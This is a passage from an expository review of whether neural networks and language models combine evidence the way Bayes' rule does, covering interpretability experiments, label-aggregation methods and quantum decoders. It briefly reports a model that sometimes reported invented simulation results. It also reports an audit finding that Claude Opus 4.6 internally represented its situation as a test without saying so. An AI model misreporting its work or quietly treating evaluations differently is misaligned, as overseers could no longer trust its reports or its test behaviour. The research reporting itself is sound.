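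An intervention tests whether the network uses the quantity. Researchers change the internal activity along the direction the probe found and check how the output responds. If that direction encodes the log-odds of a claim, increasing the encoded value by ln 2 should double the odds, and every other prediction that depends on the claim should change by the amount Bayes' rule gives. Without a known posterior, researchers could tell that the activity affects the output, but not whether the effect is the right size.

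### Small transformers that track the posterior

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built four tasks with known posteriors, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In one, a hidden one-to-one pairing links 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The transformer receives some of the pairs and must predict the partner of a new input. Each pair rules out one output and leaves the others equally likely, so after 16 pairs each of the four unused outputs has probability 1/4. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, far too many to memorise.

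In another task, a hidden state with five possible values changes over time, and the network receives one of five symbols at each step. The start of the sequence encodes how likely each change of state is and how likely each state is to produce each symbol. Suppose there are only two states and the belief in one of them is 0.8. If the state has a 90% chance of staying the same at each step, that belief falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 before the next symbol arrives. If the new symbol is twice as likely in that state as in the other, the odds double from 0.74:0.26 to 1.48:0.26, which is a probability of 0.85.

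The other tasks are estimating a linear relationship from six noisy examples and recalling which item appeared with a given cue.

Training pushes a network towards the posterior because the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct symbol. If a symbol follows a certain kind of sequence 80% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the network gives that symbol a probability of 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues prove the general result that the Bayesian predictor has the lowest possible average penalty. Their proof applies to every kind of network, so it doesn't show which kinds will learn to predict this way.

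Their main measure compares entropies, which express in bits how uncertain a prediction is. The transformer's entropy differed from the exact one by an average of 0.003 bits on the pairing task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden-state task. Matching entropy is not enough, since probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same entropy as 0.2 and 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions:

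| Task | Average divergence from the exact posterior (nats) | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing, new inputs | 0.00082 | 0.027 |
| Hidden state | 0.00011 | 0.018 |

The divergence is zero only if two distributions are identical. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The figures for the two measures are inconsistent, because the average distance can't exceed the square root of half the average divergence. That limit is about 0.020 for the pairing task and 0.007 for the hidden state. The agreement is close on either measure, but Agarwal and colleagues call it "exact", which is too strong for a gap of around two percentage points.

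Other kinds of network did worse on some or all of the tasks. The comparison used a different transformer on the hidden-state task, so the transformer error there is larger than the 0.000075 bits above.

| Network | Pairing error (bits) | Hidden-state error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
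| Plain multilayer network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The LSTM and Mamba both process a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward, but they update it with different formulas. The plain multilayer network received the whole sequence at once and had almost as many parameters as the transformer, yet it barely reduced its uncertainty on the pairing task. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to its inability to select information by content, but acknowledge that a network that pools its inputs without regard to order might do better. Attention is not essential for tracking a posterior, since Mamba has none and did best on the hidden-state task.

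Agarwal and colleagues also removed parts of the pairing transformer and found that removing any one layer made the error more than ten times as large. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. One head in the first layer mattered far more than any other, and many later heads were partly redundant. The first layer also represents different inputs by nearly perpendicular vectors, with an average cosine of 0.052. Agarwal and colleagues interpret these directions as a frame for the competing hypotheses, but random vectors of the same size have an average cosine of 0.082, so the geometry alone is weak evidence for this interpretation.

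For the hidden-state task, the researchers tested the network on sequences longer than the 20 steps used in training. They also trained a version without attention in its last two layers.

| Steps | Error of the full transformer (bits) | Error without late attention (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The full transformer has probably learned an approximation that works best at the lengths it was trained on. Its error grows smoothly past step 20 and is almost 400 times as large at step 50 as at step 20, whereas an exact procedure would not get worse with length. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth as evidence of a general step-by-step procedure, and it does count against a table of answers that stops at step 20.

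According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), these results show that a trained network can approximate posterior predictions in controlled tasks, but not that training itself is a Bayesian update of the network's weights. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that it is. Removing a head shows that the calculation needs the head, but not what the head represents.

### The shape of a belief

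In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the belief itself in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each position in a text. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. They trained a transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. A belief about the state is three probabilities that add to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state.

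Each sequence of symbols leads an ideal observer to one such point, and for this process the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol.

A flexible probe might produce a fractal from almost anything, so the researchers ran several checks. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a probe fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence was paired with the wrong one, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

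They also tested whether the network stores more than its next prediction. In another process, two random bits are followed by their exclusive-or, as with the two tank sensors. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer has to remember the first to predict the third. The distances between beliefs in the network closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). The probe for this process needed the activity of all the layers together, probably because by the final layer the network had already dropped distinctions that no longer affected the next symbol.

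Shai and colleagues found the correct belief in the network's activity, but a probe can't show that later layers use it. Later papers extend this work. Piotrowski and others (2025) argue that transformers update beliefs in sequence under constraints set by their design. Levinson (2026) searches for belief geometry with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activity as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Shai and others (2026) argue in *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* that transformers represent parts of the hidden situation separately. This can save space, since a joint belief about three independent quantities with three possible values each takes 26 numbers, while separate beliefs take six in total.

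### A network that averages first and counts later

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes via a Context-Invariant Mechanism*, point out that studies of this kind have not always included interventions and have looked at cases like those used in training. Their own experiment includes interventions and cases withheld from training.

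Their transformers read groups of three symbols. One symbol, the parent, is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two, the children, each match the parent with probability p, and the three appear in random order. In the three contexts, p is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each context has its own symbols.

When the parent comes last, predicting it means combining two conditionally independent sources. If p is 0.8, each child has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, like A's report in the running example. Two children that agree should give odds of 16:1, and two that disagree should cancel out.

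In one context for each network, Mohammadpour and Franke left the parent out of training whenever it followed both children. In that context, the network could learn what one child implies about the parent, but not what two imply together. To predict the parent correctly from both children, it would have to apply a way of combining evidence that it had learned in the other contexts.

They trained 45 networks of 4,051 parameters each, 15 for each choice of withheld context. From each training run they kept the version whose outputs came closest to the exact posterior, so the results describe each network at the point in training when it best matched Bayesian inference. The outputs were accurate on the cases seen in training. In the withheld cases, the divergence from the exact posterior was about ten times the overall average but far below that of a random baseline. The order of the first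 two symbols made little difference, as Bayes' rule requires, and once the parent was visible, one child hardly affected the prediction for the other.

The calculation starts with the vector for each symbol, which is roughly a sum of two parts. One part identifies the variable (the parent or one of the two children) and the other gives its value, plus or minus. The vectors for plus and minus lie further apart in contexts with a higher p, where a child is stronger evidence.

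Each network has two attention layers, but only one affects the answer. To identify it, Mohammadpour and Franke ran a network on two sequences with different evidence, copied one layer's attention output from one run into the other, and measured how much of the difference between the two answers this reproduced. The layer that affects the answer was the first in 31 networks and the second in 14.

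In that layer, attention depends on the positions of the symbols, not on what they are. The layer and the part of the residual stream that bypasses it together roughly average the two symbols. Each symbol has 0.54 to 0.57 times the strength it has alone, compared with 1 for a sum and 0.5 for an exact average.

Averaging looks like the wrong rule here because it gives two agreeing reports no more weight than one. One direction in the averaged vector tracks the belief about the parent, but it takes only three values: one positive, one negative, and zero if the children disagree. With p at 0.8, the exact log-odds take five values: ±1.386 after one child, ±2.773 after two that agree, and zero.

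The transformer supplies the missing count in a later step, when it normalises the final vector by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. The parts that identify the three variables add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. The vector is therefore shorter with two children than with one, and dividing by a smaller number makes everything else in the vector larger, including the belief.

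In a simplified example, suppose the part that identifies the variables has length 10 after one child and 5 after two, and that the belief has length 1 at right angles to it. After one child, the normalised belief is 1/√101, or 0.0995. After two that agree, it is 1/√26, or 0.196, which is almost exactly double. The whole calculation is approximately

> log-odds of the parent = gain from the number of children × weight of one child × direction of the evidence

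where the direction is −1, 0 or 1. For two children, this is the Bayesian product in another form, because adding two equal weights is the same as doubling their average.

This way of counting may not extend to many sources. If a network used equally spaced vectors for a parent and 100 children, 25 agreeing children would multiply the belief by about 5.7 instead of the correct 25. A network trained on such a task might learn a different arrangement.

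The network has learned a shared rule but applies it too weakly in the context withheld from training. One child gives the right log-odds there, but even two that agree give less than double. The vector's squared size falls only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so normalisation enlarges the belief too little. Mohammadpour and Franke trace the shortfall to several small misalignments between parts of the network.

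Mohammadpour and Franke tested whether the network uses the belief direction by pushing the activity along it just after the important attention layer. After one child, a push of one unit changed the parent's log-odds by slightly less than the weight of one child. The same push had a larger effect after two children, by about the factor the normalisation predicts.

They also checked the prediction for the child that had not yet appeared, which Bayes' rule ties to the parent:

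> 2 × P(child is plus) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2 × P(parent is plus) − 1)

When p is 0.8, a parent probability of 0.8 implies a child probability of 0.68. If a push raises the parent's probability to 0.94, the child's should rise to about 0.76. The networks' predictions followed this relation across the range of pushes, most closely where p was highest. A direction that only made the network favour one parent symbol would not have changed the child's probability by the right amount.

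Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that the networks perform genuine Bayesian inference on this task, and their evidence supports this better than a probe alone could. They say the results don't transfer directly to large models. Even on this task, the recovered mechanism doesn't establish that the parent causes the children, because a chain in which one child influences the parent and the parent influences the other child could produce symbols with the same probabilities.

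### What a transformer's weights could do

Other work studies what transformers can do in principle. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) constructs weights that make a transformer carry out belief propagation, the message-passing method for calculating probabilities on a factor graph. Two attention heads each copy a different neighbouring variable's current probability into the residual stream, and the next layer adds their log-odds. For example, neighbours at 0.8 and 0.4 give odds of 4 × 2/3, or a probability of 0.727. With enough rounds, the result is exact on any factor graph without loops. Coppola verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

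The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Coppola trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 random two-variable graphs. On 2,000 new graphs, its probabilities were off by an average of 0.00075. Coppola takes this to confirm that training finds the constructed weights, but the test compares only outputs. Mohammadpour and Franke's networks also come close to correct posteriors, and they do so by averaging and rescaling.

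Coppola also proves, more broadly, that every transformer with sigmoid units, which convert log-odds into probabilities, performs one round of weighted belief propagation per layer on some factor graph, whatever its weights are. The proof builds the graph from the weights so that the two calculations match, and Coppola calls it "definitional". Coppola argues that the match is still informative because nobody designed the transformer to do belief propagation. But the theorem also holds for random weights, so it doesn't show whether a network combines evidence well. It also doesn't give meanings to the variables in the graph, and it doesn't cover the many transformers, including Mohammadpour and Franke's, that use other kinds of unit.

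*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) describes a similar gap for attention alone. Suppose that exactly one position in the text is the hidden source of the needed information, and that the network's internal query arises from that source in a certain way. Then the attention weights are the posterior probabilities that each position is the source, and the attention output is the posterior mean of the positions' values. But a mean can leave out information that a prediction needs. Chedid divides the extra prediction error into information lost from the representation and error in how the output layer uses what remains. In Mohammadpour and Franke's networks, the averaged belief has lost the number of agreeing children, and the predictions are good only because another part of the vector preserves that number.

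### Where language models depart from Bayes' rule

A large language model learns mostly from ordinary text, where nobody knows the correct posterior, and its outputs often disagree with Bayes' rule on tasks where researchers do know the correct posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. Falck and others (2024) found that language models violate exchangeability, the principle that the order of interchangeable observations should not matter. Other researchers found that the models weight evidence differently depending on its position, or follow Bayes' rule only on average over many orderings. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta and others, 2025) reports more favourable results from tests on sequences of flips of a biased coin.

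Filbry and colleagues first checked whether models' probabilities are consistent enough to count as beliefs. A model that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative would accept a pair of bets that costs 1.10 and always pays back 1. When they asked three models about related events in separate conversations, they could construct sure losses in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of inconsistency. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues suggest that no persistent representation connects the conversations. If so, the model may construct a new probability in each conversation rather than store a single one that a probe could find.

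They then tested updating in an invented scientific problem, where a model had to identify one of eight fictional proteins from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt contained the prior and every probability needed to calculate the posterior. Without written reasoning, all five open models tested were far from the correct distribution after a few experiments. An ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments gave the true protein a final probability at least 30 percentage points higher than the models did.

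With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. A harder version of the task required integrals that have no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method needed but could not run one, and sometimes reported invented results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

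A model that reasons in writing combines evidence over many passes through the network, and each pass takes the text from earlier passes as input. An investigator should therefore look at that text as well as inside the network. If the model writes a program to combine the evidence, the program is an explicit rule that a person can inspect, although the choice of rule still comes from the network.

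Departures from Bayes' rule are hard to measure. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares models' final probabilities with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. It finds statistically significant deviations but broadly accurate answers. But in one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio makes the correct posterior 1 whatever the prior was, so these cases hardly test how a model combines a prior with evidence.

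*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gave models courtroom evidence. Large models' probabilities correlated moderately with those given by Bayes' rule, but still differed from them even when the prompt told the models to follow the rule. The same models could closely imitate several non-Bayesian rules when the prompt supplied the formulas. A mechanism that researchers recover under one prompt may therefore not describe how the same model combines evidence under another.

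### How far recovery reaches in frontier models

In Shao and colleagues' problems with repeated reports, the outputs of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol closely matched a known posterior. Outsiders can't fit a probe to the models' activations or intervene on them, because the companies keep the weights secret. Both models also had reasoning switched on, so they may have done part of the calculation in text.

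Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have become less ambitious about explaining their models completely. Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand how its models work by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

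Anthropic made this change partly because written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models also combine evidence without writing out the steps, readers will learn less from the text, and methods that inspect internal activity will matter more.

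*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method for translating a model's internal activity into words. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns a vector of internal activity into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers corroborated this with other methods.

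Such a description might reveal that a model has detected a conflict between two reports. It is less likely to show how much weight each report received or whether the model counted a copied report twice. Training also rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful explanation, so a claim about how a model combined its evidence would still need to be tested with an intervention.

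In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding the network directly. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In image models, ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%, without changing model size or training data. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

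Someone who studies neurons one at a time could miss a combining rule, even a correct one. In Mohammadpour and Franke's networks, the number of agreeing reports affects the answer through the length of the whole vector, and finding this effect required tracing a division that involves all 16 of the vector's values.

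## How much accuracy does an explicit rule give up?

An explicit rule gives up no accuracy if its factors and dependences are right. Suppose a claim has probability p given all the evidence, and someone forecasts q. The expected squared error, which is the Brier score from Douven's experiment, is

> p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the same for every forecaster. The second is zero only if q equals p, the answer Bayes' rule gives. A network that sees the same evidence can match this answer but can't beat it on average. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Bayesian way of combining labellers' votes is also perfectly calibrated.

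Both results assume that the written model describes how the sources behave. If it doesn't, a network with enough past cases may do better, because it learns from how often the answers turned out right.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose half of all claims are true, source A is right 80% of the time whether a claim is true or false, and source B always copies A. When both report "true", multiplying their likelihood ratios (4 × 4) gives odds of 16:1. The correct odds are 4:1, because B's report adds no evidence.

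| Rule | Confidence in its answer | Share of answers that are right | Average squared error | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.941 | 80% | 0.180 | 0.615 |
| Correct rule | 0.800 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 |

The log penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the rule assigned to the true answer. Both rules pick the same answer every time, so counting right answers doesn't reveal the mistake. But the mistake can change the answer once an independent source disagrees. If source C's report has a likelihood ratio of 1/6, the correct odds are 4:6, so the claim is probably false. The product gives 16:6, which implies that the claim is probably true.

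A fitted rule can correct this without anyone noticing the copying. Let the rule be

> log-odds = w × (weight of A's report + weight of B's report)

In past cases, the shared answer was right 80% of the time, so the best fit is w = 0.5, which turns 16:1 into 4:1. If B copied A in a random half of cases and otherwise worked independently with the same accuracy, the correct odds when the two reports agree would be 6:1, and the best fit would be about w = 0.65. Someone who knew about the copying could write the same correction into an explicit rule. Training helps most when nobody knows about the dependences or there are too many to write down.

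The fitted rule can also become less accurate than the product if B stops copying and starts doing its own research. Two agreeing reports then justify 16:1, which the product gives, but the fitted rule still gives 4:1 until someone retrains it.

### Why scarce data favours the fixed rule

Every number estimated from past cases has some error. If a model has the right form and d adjustable numbers, this error adds about d / (2n) to its log penalty after n past cases, by a standard large-sample approximation. A fixed rule avoids this error, but if its assumptions are wrong, they add a penalty that doesn't shrink with more cases.

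In the copying example, the product's excess loss is 0.615 − 0.500, or 0.115, and it doesn't shrink with more cases. Estimating one number from data adds less loss than that after about five past cases. Estimating 16 numbers, as many as Douven's regression has, takes about 70 cases to reach the same point. This approximation doesn't apply to a network with thousands of fitted numbers and only 160 cases, though Douven's network did have a worse Brier score than the regression trained on the same questions.

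Explicit rules can run short of data too. The reliability model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 gives each labeller a table of how often they choose each label for each true answer. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two language models, A and B, and writes the probability that the true answer is k as

> P(k) ∝ prior of k × P(A's label if k is true) × P(B's label if k is true)

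This is the Bayesian product with estimated factors. Each labeller has a K × K table, where K is the number of possible answers. The estimation alternates between working out the probable answers from the current tables and updating the tables from those answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contrasts this with GLAD, which has only one ability number per labeller and one difficulty number per item, but assumes that a labeller's errors are symmetric.

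### Estimating reliability without true labels

FlyingSquid, one of the label models in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, estimates reliability from agreement alone, with a formula for groups of three sources. For a yes-or-no question, let aᵢ be twice source i's accuracy minus 1, and let mᵢⱼ be the share of items on which sources i and j agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the sources err independently and equally often on both answers, mᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and therefore

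> a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)

If three sources have accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, their values of a are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Then m₁₂ is 0.30, m₁₃ is 0.24 and m₂₃ is 0.20, and the formula gives √0.36 = 0.6, the right value for the first source. The negative square root would also fit, so the method needs the same assumption as data programming, that sources do better than chance.

If the second source instead copies the first, the two always agree, so m₁₂ is 1, while m₁₃ and m₂₃ are both 0.24. The formula then gives a₁ = 1, so the original and its copy both appear 100% accurate. The independent third source appears 62% accurate instead of 70%. A product that uses these estimates counts the copied report twice and treats it as infallible.

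A reliability model can help a lot when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who voted independently. Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote when some annotators were adversarial, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more often when none were. Results with real sources have been more mixed.

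### A network trained on invented votes

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, trained one network to combine the votes in any dataset. They started from an explicit rule whose only assumption is that, for each answer, more than half of the sources are better than random guessing. The rule averages all the labellings of the items that are consistent with this assumption. They proved that this average minimises the expected squared error if all the consistent labellings are equally likely. But the number of labellings can double with each added item, so nobody can compute the average for a real dataset.

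Wu and colleagues generated random votes and labels, discarded the roughly 80% of attempts that broke the assumption, and trained the network to predict the labels from the votes. With enough of this invented data, the best network approaches the ideal average. People can state that average as a rule in one sentence, although they can't follow the network's own calculation. The theory's weak point is that it treats all consistent patterns of labels as equally likely, which they aren't in real data.

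The design is a graph network with one node per vote. In each layer, a node combines its own vector with averages over the votes from the same source, over the votes on the same item, and over all votes. The order of the sources therefore can't affect the answer.

| Method | Average score on 14 real datasets |
|---|---|
| Hyper Label Model | 69.0 |
| Constrained Label Learning | 67.6 |
| MeTaL | 65.5 |
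| Majority vote | 65.0 |
| Data programming | 60.6 |
| Dawid-Skene | 44.5 |

The scores are accuracy or F1, depending on the dataset. The gain of 1.4 points over the best earlier method is larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.2, but the variation between datasets matters more. If we treat the 14 datasets as a sample, the gain has a standard error of about 0.6, so the gain is probably real but could easily be half or twice as large on other tasks.

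The network's average gain over majority vote is 4.0 points, but this comparison is less certain. The network won on five datasets, tied on five and lost on four. The standard error across datasets is about 2.6, and 2.4 of the 4.0 points came from a single income dataset, where the score rose from 22.2 to 56.1. Dawid-Skene's average is low partly because it failed completely on some datasets, including the income data, where its F1 score was zero.

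When Wu and colleagues replaced the graph network with simpler networks, the best of them averaged 61.8, below majority vote. Fine-tuning the graph network on true labels helped once more than 40 were available. The fine-tuned network beat three alternatives when there were fewer than 1,000 true labels, but with more than that, it only tied with the AMCL-CC method and a random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees.

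### Weights that change with the item

In *End-to-End Weak Supervision*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) let a source's weight depend on the item. For example, a keyword rule may be reliable for short reviews but not for sarcastic ones. In their system, WeaSEL, one network uses the item and the votes to give each source a weight, then adds up the weighted votes to get a probable label. Another network predicts the label from the item alone. They train each network to match the other's predictions, without any true labels.

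The table gives F1 scores on a 0–100 scale, with standard deviations over seven training runs. The factor-graph column gives the score of the best of three existing label models for each task.

| Task | WeaSEL | Best factor-graph model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses in news articles | 51.98 ± 1.60 | 49.94 ± 1.47 | 40.67 ± 2.01 |
| Professor or teacher | 86.98 ± 0.45 | 85.12 ± 0.54 | 85.44 ± 0.37 |
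| Film reviews, 136 sources | 82.10 ± 0.45 | 82.22 ± 0.18 | 80.86 ± 0.28 |
| Film reviews, 12 sources | 77.22 ± 1.02 | 74.45 ± 0.58 | 74.13 ± 0.31 |
| Amazon reviews | 86.60 ± 0.71 | 80.54 ± 0.41 | 84.20 ± 0.52 |

On Amazon reviews, WeaSEL beats majority vote by 2.4 points. The 6.1-point gain that Rühling Cachay and colleagues highlight is over the factor-graph models, all of which did worse than majority vote there. The 2.4-point gain is well outside the variation between runs, as are most of the other gains, but the difference on film reviews with 136 sources is not. That variation doesn't include the uncertainty from having only five tasks. WeaSEL's combining network also takes the item itself as input, which the other label models don't, so some of its advantage may come from the extra evidence.

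### Re-tests with majority vote

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) built harder labelling tasks with more classes, rarer classes or specialist content. They combined the votes with each label model, trained a language model on the result, and then fine-tuned it on some correct labels. They compared this model with one trained on the correct labels alone. Scores in the table are F1 for the contract task and accuracy for the others. Snorkel is a widely used factor-graph system.

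| Task and number of correct labels | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Snorkel | FlyingSquid | Correct labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, 100 | 0.625 ± 0.018 | 0.610 ± 0.020 | 0.617 ± 0.012 | 0.606 ± 0.010 | 0.504 ± 0.030 |
| Chemistry, 1,607 | 0.820 ± 0.004 | 0.820 ± 0.005 | 0.814 ± 0.004 | 0.813 ± 0.006 | 0.816 ± 0.007 |
| Unfair contract terms, 200 | 0.582 ± 0.036 | 0.572 ± 0.038 | 0.557 ± 0.020 | 0.352 ± 0.037 | 0.347 ± 0.020 |
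| Voice commands, 127 | 0.811 ± 0.004 | 0.797 ± 0.010 | 0.811 ± 0.007 | 0.751 ± 0.011 | 0.753 ± 0.014 |
| Voice commands, 2,033 | 0.899 ± 0.002 | 0.893 ± 0.002 | 0.899 ± 0.002 | 0.894 ± 0.002 | 0.898 ± 0.003 |

Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and Snorkel mostly score within each other's error bars. FlyingSquid is clearly worse on the contract terms, where more than 90% of the sentences belong to one class, and on voice commands when correct labels are scarce. The choice of label model hardly matters with more than 1,500 correct labels. The researchers tried two more elaborate ways of training on the noisy labels, COSINE and ARS2, and neither consistently improved on majority vote. They did not test the Hyper Label Model or WeaSEL.

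CrowdFM, a newer network, is trained once and can then be applied to any dataset, like the Hyper Label Model. In *Towards a Foundation Model for Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier universal models performed poorly on real crowds because they ignored how people label. They report that CrowdFM matches or surpasses methods fitted separately to each dataset on 22 real benchmarks.

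### Calibration

These comparisons mostly measure accuracy, which would not reveal the error in the copying example. Singer and colleagues instead measured calibration on 39 datasets with human labellers, using the average gap in percentage points between a method's confidence and how often it is right.

Majority vote was underconfident, while Dawid-Skene, GLAD and CrowdFM were overconfident. Suppose each of ten independent labellers is right 70% of the time, and seven of them say "yes" to a question where "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. The share of votes is 0.7, but the Bayesian odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30:1, a probability of 0.97. Singer and colleagues prove that as a typical crowd grows, the share of votes can become calibrated only if the labellers are, on average, almost always right.

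They then applied temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add to 1. They chose T using cases with known answers. In the copying example, T = 2 turns odds of 16:1 into 4:1.

| Method | Calibration gap | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Dawid-Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 |

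The network has no clear advantage before scaling and a small one afterwards, but Singer and colleagues give no error bars for these averages. Scaling helps majority vote much less, probably because a 70% share means something different with ten voters than with a hundred, and a single T adjusts both in the same way. Averaging each method's output with those of majority vote and Dawid-Skene before scaling reduced majority vote's gap to 8.5 but raised Dawid-Skene's to 7.2.

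Averaging forecasts creates a similar problem. Schulz, Köhler and Lerch (2026), in *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles*, explain that an average of different calibrated forecasts is no longer calibrated, because it is too spread out. If the individual forecasts are overconfident, as those from neural networks often are, the extra spread usually helps. They propose a rule that averages the forecasts' quantiles (the values below which a given share of the probability lies) and corrects the result with only two learned numbers, a weight and a shift. On twelve benchmark datasets, this rule often beat the plain average of the forecast distributions.

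### Decoders for quantum computers

Quantum error correction is a harder test for networks, because the explicit methods start from a detailed model of the noise. A quantum computer spreads one protected bit over many error-prone qubits and repeatedly checks whether neighbouring qubits are consistent. Each check is a source of evidence, and a program called a decoder combines the results to judge whether the protected bit has flipped.

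A matching decoder pairs up the checks that signalled a problem in the way that requires the most probable set of errors. A tensor-network decoder adds up the probabilities of all the error patterns that fit the checks. This brings it close to the Bayesian answer for its noise model, but the decoder is too slow for practical use.

*Learning High-Accuracy Error Decoding for Quantum Processors* (Bausch, Senior and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaQubit, a transformer trained on simulated errors and then on a limited amount of data from the real device. On the larger of two codes run on Google's Sycamore processor, AlphaQubit's error rate per round of checks was about 2.75%, compared with about 2.9% for the tensor network. This 6% reduction is several times the statistical uncertainty. AlphaQubit also made about 30% fewer errors than a matching decoder that allows for some correlations. Since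 the tensor network is nearly optimal for its noise model, its higher error rate probably comes mostly from what that model leaves out.

AlphaQubit also stayed accurate on one kind of data unlike its training data, with simulations of up to 100,000 rounds of checks after training on up to 25. In simulations of larger codes, it received graded measurements as well as yes-or-no results, so its advantage there may come partly from the extra evidence.

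Both kinds of decoder have since improved. *Efficient Near-Optimal Decoding of the Surface Code through Ensembling* (Shutty, Newman and Villalonga, 2024) combined many slightly different matching decoders and came close to the best possible accuracy for a known noise model. The original AlphaQubit was too slow to correct errors as they happened on this type of hardware. *A Scalable and Real-Time Neural Decoder for Topological Quantum Codes* (Senior and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaQubit's successor needs less than a microsecond per round on codes considerably larger than Sycamore's, and is more accurate than the leading real-time decoders.

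Small codes would suit the probes and interventions used on small transformers, because a computer can calculate the exact posterior for a simulated noise model. On a real device nobody knows the exact posterior, so the part of the network's advantage that comes from unmodelled noise is the hardest to interpret.

### Panels of AI judges

Language models that label or score the same text often share training data and design, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that shared mistakes violate the independence assumption behind Dawid-Skene and GLAD, and cites a proof that correlated errors can change which label is most probable. The disagreement with source C in the copying example is one such case.

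Simple voting still helps. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a majority vote of language models agreed better with individual human coders than the average single model did, by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote of the humans gave a similar gain, 0.08. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that voting helped especially when the models came from different families. In *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation* (2026), a crowd of small models beat its individual members, and adding human labels improved the results further.

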